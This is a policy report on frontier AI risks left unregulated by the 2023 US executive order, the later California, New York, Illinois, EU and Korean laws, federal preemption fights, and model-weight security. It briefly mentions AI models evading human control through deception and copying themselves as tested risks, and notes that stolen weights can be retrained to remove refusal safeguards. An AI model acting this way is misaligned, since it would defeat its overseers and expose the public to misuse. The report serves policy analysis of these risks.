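# Frontier AI risks left unregulated by the 2023 US executive order, and the later laws that took them up

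## What the 2023 order required and what its critics found missing

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* on artificial intelligence was in force in the United States from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. Most of its roughly 20,000 words directed federal agencies to write studies, plans and guidelines on subjects from civil rights to immigration. Section 4.2 also directed the Department of Commerce to require private companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

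The order set almost no rules for how frontier AI developers should behave. Within days, commentators began listing what it lacked, and the list grew to include security standards for the models themselves, rules for models that a company uses internally, compulsory testing, monitoring after release, incident reporting and liability for harm. The order did address some of these subjects, but more weakly than its critics wanted. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea now have laws that cover parts of the list.

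### Models, weights, compute and red teams

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called model weights. A computer trains the model by repeatedly feeding it examples (mostly text, in the case of a chatbot), comparing its predictions with the actual data, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who copies the file of trained weights can run the model, and can often remove the safeguards that its developer added.

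Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it in advance from the hardware and the length of the run, whereas nobody can tell from a plan how dangerous a model will be. But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a military-affairs think tank, called it a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

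Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The 2023 order instead used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. To qualify, the model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

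Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. A red team might pose as someone planning a poisoning, or try to coax the model into writing an attack on a power company's network, and record how far it gets. The Biden administration's definition covered misuse, discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior.

### The reporting duties in section 4.2

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one.

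Companies had to report their current and planned training work and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". They also had to report who owned and who held each model's weights, and how they protected those weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on that guidance, and anything they had done in response. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

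The order also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to disclose its existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count, and set these thresholds for the meantime:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | For scale |
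|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23, about 318 times less |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | About a third of GPT-3's training compute |
| A cluster in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

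The comparisons with GPT-3 and the H100 use figures from *The AI Executive Order*, an alert published by the law firm Morrison Foerster on 7 November 2023. A cluster just large enough to be reportable, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer, but the government would still learn about both reportable models and the clusters that could produce them.

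No model had passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed it. According to TIME, the research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had taken about a fifth of that amount. Epoch also found that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. An official told a briefing that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but cover the next generation.

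On 26 January 2024, just inside the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the disclosures were about to begin. In September the department proposed making the survey a regular requirement, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a developer would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The draft also tightened the definition of a cluster by raising the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and excluding "sparsity", a way of skipping multiplications by zero that can double a chip's rated speed, from the count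 of operations.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at that point, and the threshold for models was still higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Everything the companies submitted would stay confidential unless the president determined that withholding it harmed the national defense.

### What the critics named, and when

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole order the day after it was signed, wrote in *On the Executive Order* that if you train a model above the threshold, you must report that and your safety precautions, "but can do what you want". He supported the order as a foundation for later action and thought the thresholds were well chosen, but he warned that people might mistake the order itself for action.

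In a DC Journal op-ed in the months after the signing, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they did but were not required to do any. They also had to describe the safety measures they took in response, but the order set no minimum for those measures and left each developer to judge whether it had done enough. The wording of section 4.2 supports his reading. A developer that tested thoroughly therefore had more to report, some of it perhaps embarrassing, than one that did no testing. Green-Lowe found the same weakness in a neighboring provision, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The government would learn of such a sale but would have no new way to block it.

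Helen Toner, then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told TIME in the week of the signing that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company tested its model and found it dangerous. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order*, published on 1 November 2023, raised the same doubt. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, was more confident. She said on television that the reports would let her department judge whether a company's precautions were enough, and that it would hold companies accountable. However, Section 4.2 set no standard for judging the precautions and stated no consequence for a company whose precautions fell short.

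The order also left out licensing and liability, which observers noticed at once. A licensing system would require developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing a frontier model. Axios pointed out that the order omitted one even though Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had endorsed the idea. Mowshowitz remarked on the absence of both licensing and liability. The computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani welcomed the omissions in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published on 31 October 2023. They argued that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability keeps falling, so a licensing system would need ever more intrusive surveillance to work. They also argued that serious liability would amount to a ban on publishing model weights, because developers cannot police what people do with a model after downloading it.

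The same three authors came closest to naming the gap in monitoring. They complained of a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements, which meant the public would not learn, among other things, how people used the models and what effects followed. They wanted this information published, but did not go as far as demanding that developers monitor their models after release and act on what they found. Still, they identified the right gap, since red-teaming takes place mostly before release and section 4.2 required little after it.

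On 20 July 2023, CNAS (2023) recommended that the government require minimum cybersecurity standards at data centers capable of producing frontier models, because dangerous models are so hard to contain once they spread. Three months later, Biden's order required companies to describe how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard, so a company with poor security could fully comply by describing it accurately.

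Incident reporting and internal use seem to have become prominent concerns later. The early assessments by TIME, Axios, Green-Lowe, and Narayanan and colleagues don't list either as an omission, though others may well have raised them in 2023. California later made reporting critical safety incidents a legal duty. The gap on internal use was easy to overlook because section 4.2 applied whether or not a model was released. A developer had to report on a model it was still training, or one it never meant to sell, and the tests for self-copying concerned a danger that could arise inside the company's own network. But the government would have learned only that such a model existed and how it had performed in tests, and nothing limited how the developer then used it.

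### Where the order did touch these subjects

Biden's order addressed what happens to AI systems after release. Its statement of principles, in section 2(a), lists "post-deployment performance monitoring" among the means of ensuring that AI systems work as intended and resist misuse. The drafters turned that principle into specific instructions in one field, health care. Section 8 directed the Department of Health and Human Services to plan for long-term safety monitoring of AI in medicine, and to work out what it would need to check AI tools against real-world data once they were on the market. It also gave the department a year to set up an AI safety program with Patient Safety Organizations, which join a federal list voluntarily. The program was to establish a common way of identifying clinical errors resulting from AI, and to specify a central repository for tracking incidents that harmed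 patients, caregivers or others.

That is a basic form of incident reporting, but its scope was narrow. The instructions bound a government department, and the program covered AI in health-care settings. It did not require a frontier developer to report that its model had helped someone break into a bank.

The order also affirmed, in section 2(e), that organizations using AI still had to meet their existing legal obligations, including any liability for injuries. Section 4.4 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president a report recommending how to regulate models that might help people make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. The drafters saw such reports as a step toward rules, which alarmed the order's opponents.

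### The case that it went too far

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, thought even the duty to report was a mistake. He objected to the use of a wartime statute, which in his view made AI look like a weapon. He also argued that as computing power gets cheaper, a compute threshold that covers only the largest companies today will in a few years cover small ones, which have no compliance departments, and that reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. Ng wanted governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices that use AI, and not the underlying models. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, feared that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into de facto regulation without Congress acting, and that many small interventions would weaken a culture of innovation that had served the United States well.

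The burden in 2024 was light. Commerce estimated that answering its proposed survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 of them, each would have spent about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time, and these companies could afford some of the largest computers in the world. But Ng and Thierer were mainly predicting what would follow. The order did not last long enough to test their prediction, and Mowshowitz, who favored the reporting rules, granted that it was reasonable to worry about regulation ratcheting upward. The order let the Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold as compute got cheaper, but it also let her lower it.

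Critics on both sides also doubted that the threshold would cover the right models. Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models just below it, as Nvidia had designed chips just under the limits of US export controls. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can cheaply retrain it to behave quite differently, and nobody would have to report the altered model.

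### Why the order was mostly about information

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. Biden based section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the government direct industry toward military needs. Congress has renewed the act dozens of times and widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

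The relevant part of the Act is section 705, as the Institute for Law & AI explained in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* in July 2024. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he thinks it necessary to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce based its case on those studies. It argued in the draft rule that makers of military equipment would come to depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build them, how reliably the models worked, how well their developers protected them and what an enemy might do with them. Each heading in section 4.2 corresponds to one of these questions.

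Even this use of the Act was unusual. The Institute for Law & AI noted that Commerce normally used section 705 for one-time industry surveys, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, whereas Biden wanted reports that continued indefinitely. But it considered the main public objections legally dubious. These were that the Act concerns production and that AI presented no national emergency. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to define the permitted uses more tightly, arguing that a president who can call any industry relevant to defense can plan the economy. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) called the part of the Act that contains section 705 a "potpourri" of administrative provisions. They accepted that it lets officials question companies and inspect their records, but doubted that it could force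 a developer to submit a model for vetting.

Experts disagreed over whether Biden could have used the Defense Production Act to stop a dangerous model. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told TIME that the government had used the Act to make companies produce things against their will, and could equally make them stop, or even order them to delete a model. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that would be "a stretch" and would invite a lawsuit. The closest existing power is in Title I of the Act, which lets the president put government contracts first and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could use it to steer chips toward developers that met safety conditions. But no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and a later commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called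 these broader authorities "largely untested". Blanchard's view is the stronger one, at least as a forecast, because a president who wanted to halt a model this way would have had no modern precedent to cite in court.

A general safety standard or licensing system for AI developers would therefore almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. The president had even less power over liability, since a power to demand information cannot create a duty to compensate people for harm. That duty governs claims between private parties, and in the United States it comes mostly from state courts and legislatures.

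The order does contain one rule with real force, which draws on the president's leverage over federal funding. Section 4.4 directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screened their orders. Green-Lowe cited this as proof that the administration could act firmly when it chose to. The comparison is a little unfair, since biology laboratories live on federal grants and the government could attach conditions to those grants without a new law. It had no similar leverage over the companies building frontier models. Toner concluded in 2023 that the order put "the ball in Congress's court".

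Congress had not put the 2023 order's requirements into law when President Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Axios had warned that a later administration could reverse an executive order. That month Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes as the first in a series of measures to speed up AI adoption and lighten regulation. Concern about national security later brought a partial return to oversight. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, set up a process in which the government may examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, but Fortune (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. That September, the White House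 announced a further order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Publish, report or meet a standard

Binding rules have come instead from states and other countries, and they impose different duties on developers. A duty to publish requires a developer to describe its practices publicly, so that customers, journalists and courts can hold it to what it said. A duty to report requires it to give information to a government, which may keep that information confidential. A duty to meet a standard requires it to reach a set level of safety, which it can fail to do even after disclosing everything.

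Section 4.2 required companies only to report to the government. The reports were confidential, and a company complied as long as its answers were true and complete, whatever they revealed. To protect model weights, a law might require a developer to post its security policy on its website, send that policy to an agency, or keep the weights behind defenses strong enough to stop a specified kind of attacker. Only the last would make poor security itself unlawful. Laws on testing or incidents can differ in the same way, so a comparison should establish whether each law makes the developer publish, report or meet a standard.

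## The later laws and the companies they cover

Since the 2023 order, California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have enacted laws on frontier models. Each law can close a gap left by the order only for the developers it covers, and only once it is in force. As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Models covered | Developers covered |
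|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations in training | Any, but most duties apply only if group revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; starts 1 January 2027, with the main duties a year later | As in California | As in California |
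| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Applied since 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations, or chosen by the European Commission | Any size |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, plus further conditions | Any size |

### California's two attempts

The California legislature passed the state's first bill on frontier models, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and it would have forbidden developers to release any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Developers would have needed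 a way to shut a model down completely, a requirement that went well beyond anything the EU's negotiators had considered. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom mainly objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on what a better law would contain. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report treats transparency as the key to better research on frontier safety and proposes that independent experts test the models. The group accepted training compute as a useful measure for deciding which models to cover, but advised lawmakers to combine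 it with other measures.

Wiener's second bill became law exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, credits the working group with "sound principles" and says that its purpose is "to create more transparency". It leaves out the vetoed bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its duties on companies other than developers. SB 53 instead mostly requires large developers to publish and report information, including a safety framework and certain risks and incidents that they must report to the state. Each large developer must also comply with its framework, and so must meet a standard it has set for itself.

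The new law did little to address Newsom's complaint about scope. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which further narrows the group of developers with full duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

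SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test partly addresses Andrew Ng's worry that a compute threshold would eventually cover small companies. Under SB 53, a small company that exceeds the threshold has only a few light duties. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's work is. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would not count as large under the law, however powerful its models, while a retailer with one ambitious research team easily could.

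From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would still have to pass a new law to change the definitions.

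SB 53 also does little about retrained copies of published models, the gap that Narayanan and colleagues found in the 2023 order. The law counts a developer's later training together with the original run, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting its own training into stages. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. On the natural reading, that excludes a company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it slightly, even if the retraining removes the model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original.

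### New York, Illinois and the pending bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. In early 2026, the amendment, S.8828, replaced most of the text with definitions and thresholds close to California's. According to CSIS, a requirement for outside evaluation was also dropped before the final version, after fierce opposition. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 is therefore likely to describe the earlier text.

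Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, much of which repeats SB 53 word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. On 1 January 2027, large developers must begin filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, and whistleblower protections take effect. The duties to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit begin on 1 January 2028. California and New York do not require such an audit.

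Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, considers the three laws a de facto national standard because frontier developers offer the same models across the country. This view is plausible for the duties the laws share, but less certain for the Illinois audit, which no other state requires and no developer must undergo before 2028.

Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts' S. 2630 follow the same pattern. Michigan's bill would require outside audits, as the Illinois law does, while the Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Both bills were still at an early stage in June 2026, and CSIS judged Michigan's far from final approval. Both legislatures end their two-year sessions around the new year, and a bill that has not passed by then must start again.

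### The European Union, South Korea and three countries without a frontier law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mainly regulates the uses of AI, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models directly. That chapter places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the Union. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new act.

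These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market before that 2025 date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how a developer can meet the act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

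CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws cover deaths, serious injuries and property damage on a large scale. The EU rules also cover mass manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have arrangements for dealing with safety incidents. The decree that implements it sets a threshold of 10^26 cumulative operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. These conditions make it harder to predict from compute alone which systems the law covers. The government has promised not to impose fines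 for at least a year after the act took effect.

Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and cooperation between companies and the government, but places no binding safety duties on frontier developers. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, including security assessments, but these depend on the kind of service rather than how powerful the model is. The United Kingdom appears to have no binding safety rules for frontier developers, although its government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

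### One developer under each law

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. The company has annual revenue of $400 million and is not part of a larger group.

Pretraining alone would leave the model below California's threshold, but SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the model passes the threshold about two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of training. The text of the 2023 order did not specify whether stages after pretraining counted.

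The company is not a large frontier developer, though, so it has few duties in California. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report any critical safety incident to the state, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish employees who work on those risks for reporting them. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so California could not use them against this company if it failed to meet its duties.

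New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, so the company will also be in the lower tier there and would not need the Illinois audit. New York's original law would probably have covered it in full. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the training would cost roughly $150 million, well above the old $100 million spending threshold.

In the EU, the same model passes the compute threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining and ends at 11 times that threshold. There is no revenue test, so if the company offers the model in Europe, it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, just as a company a hundred times its size would. In South Korea, the model also exceeds the compute threshold, but whether the law covers it depends on the decree's other conditions.

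Small changes to the facts alter these results considerably. If a conglomerate with large revenues buys a controlling stake in the company, California's full duties apply, because the law combines their revenues. If the company's own revenue rises to $600 million in 2026, it counts as large from the start of 2027. If it skips reinforcement learning and stops at 8 × 10^25 operations, it has no duties under any of the three state laws, but its position in Europe stays the same.

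### How Washington could override the state laws

Under the US Constitution, Congress can preempt state laws, either by passing a valid federal law that overrides conflicting state laws or by barring states from a whole field. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but the second attempt also failed to become law.

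President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing *Executive Order 14365* in December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies only on lawsuits and funding limits. SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or California changes it.

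According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a federal law that would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their control over where data centers are built, and decisions about their own use of AI. But the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. On its face, this proposal would rule out all three state frontier laws.

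In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious bill to build on this idea. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged its requirements for frontier models the most important part for many companies. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

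Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two other members from each party. It would require the largest developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said the bill ties coverage to a developer's investment in AI research and development (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Unlike the state laws, a bill with that test could cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell.

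Critics of the June draft welcomed the change. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI developers, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". But the narrowing may not help the three state frontier laws. According to its sponsors, the bill sets a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would gain more freedom to regulate AI in other ways.

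In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would have overridden state AI laws.

None of this had become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the cost of electricity for AI. Democrats then won control of Congress starting in January, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party was convinced the speed of AI development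 demands action. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that bills were still in committee while members discussed plans for the next Congress. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

A federal frontier law will probably displace at least part of the state laws, even after the change of majority. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are Democrats, and one of them, Scott Peters, argued for it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Trump, whose administration has repeatedly asked for preemption, would also have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

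### Clauses that defer to federal rules

All three state laws let a developer meet some state requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, but they differ in how much of the state requirements that standard can replace.

California's clause covers only incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates California's law if it fails to follow that document. Federal guidance that is not binding in itself would therefore become binding on any developer that chose this route. The rest of SB 53, including the safety framework, would still apply.

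Illinois would give developers broader credit for following a federal standard than the other two states do, but on a stricter condition. In the version of SB 315 that the state's Senate passed, a developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the other two states do not impose this condition. A federal rule that required only incident reports could therefore satisfy California's clause but not Illinois's.

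SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter for developers that supply the military, but a contract that merely covers the same subject would not trigger it. SB 53 overrides rules on catastrophic risk that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, while New York's law has no provision on local rules.

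### Whether a patchwork is a good reason to wait

Companies and their allies in Congress object to state laws mainly because of the cost of complying with many different ones. They also argue that a company must build one model for the whole country, so the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the rest. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but it endorsed SB 53 the following month because it thought AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement.

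The three frontier laws differ in small ways. A developer with a critical safety incident will have to notify California within 15 days, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours. It can avoid most of the confusion by meeting the shortest deadline everywhere. The Illinois audit will cost more, but only companies with revenue above $500 million will have to pay for it. The complaint about differing state laws is much stronger for AI law as a whole, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on everything from hiring to chatbots, but it does not justify removing three laws that lawmakers deliberately modeled on each other.

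The White House's argument about national security deserves more weight. A state emergency agency has no intelligence service and no authority over exports, so it may be badly placed to judge whether a foreign government could steal a model or use it to design a weapon. But that is an argument for a capable federal regulator, which Congress has not created, and Trump's review process of June 2026 is voluntary.

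When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", Capitol News Illinois reported. CSIS argued more mildly that the states had tested several approaches, that the heaviest had failed and the moderate ones had passed, and that Congress should learn from the results instead of treating them as an obstacle.

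The states have the stronger argument on timing, since Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law more than three years after the 2023 order. The effects of preemption would also depend heavily on whether federal rules replaced the state ones. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with federal ones, including audits that most states do not require. A moratorium alone would leave American developers with no binding rules written for frontier models except those of the foreign markets where they operate.

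## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can duplicate them, run them on any suitable computers and pass them on, and the developer cannot recover or switch off the stolen copies. The 2023 order asked companies to report how they protected their weights but set no minimum level of protection.

Theft also removes most of a model's safeguards. When people use a model through the developer's website, the developer can screen their requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts. These defenses run on the developer's computers and are not part of the stolen file. The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) considered this much worse than losing expensive intellectual property.

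Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. The research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), but might be able to work that out from the weights. Leading models have already leaked irreversibly. RAND cited one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, though it treated one of the two cases as debatable.

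### What a binding standard must settle

A law that sets a minimum level of security has to specify which attackers a developer must withstand, which measures the developer must take, who checks those measures and when the duty begins.

The cost of protecting model weights depends largely on which attackers the law requires developers to stop. Good passwords and prompt software updates will stop most amateurs, while a foreign intelligence service may get past anything short of a purpose-built data center. The law must also list the measures it expects, or say how a developer can show that its own measures are good enough. Someone has to test those measures, because even organizations that spend heavily on security can be wrong about how safe they are. RAND's examples of serious breaches include ones at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies.

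The starting date matters because weights are worth stealing long before release, and a duty that began at release would not cover that period. Developers save partly trained versions of a model throughout training, and their researchers work with the finished model before customers do.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed a scale of security levels that matches defenses to classes of attacker. It interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop. Each level includes all the defenses of the levels below it.

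| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access limited to those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
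| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
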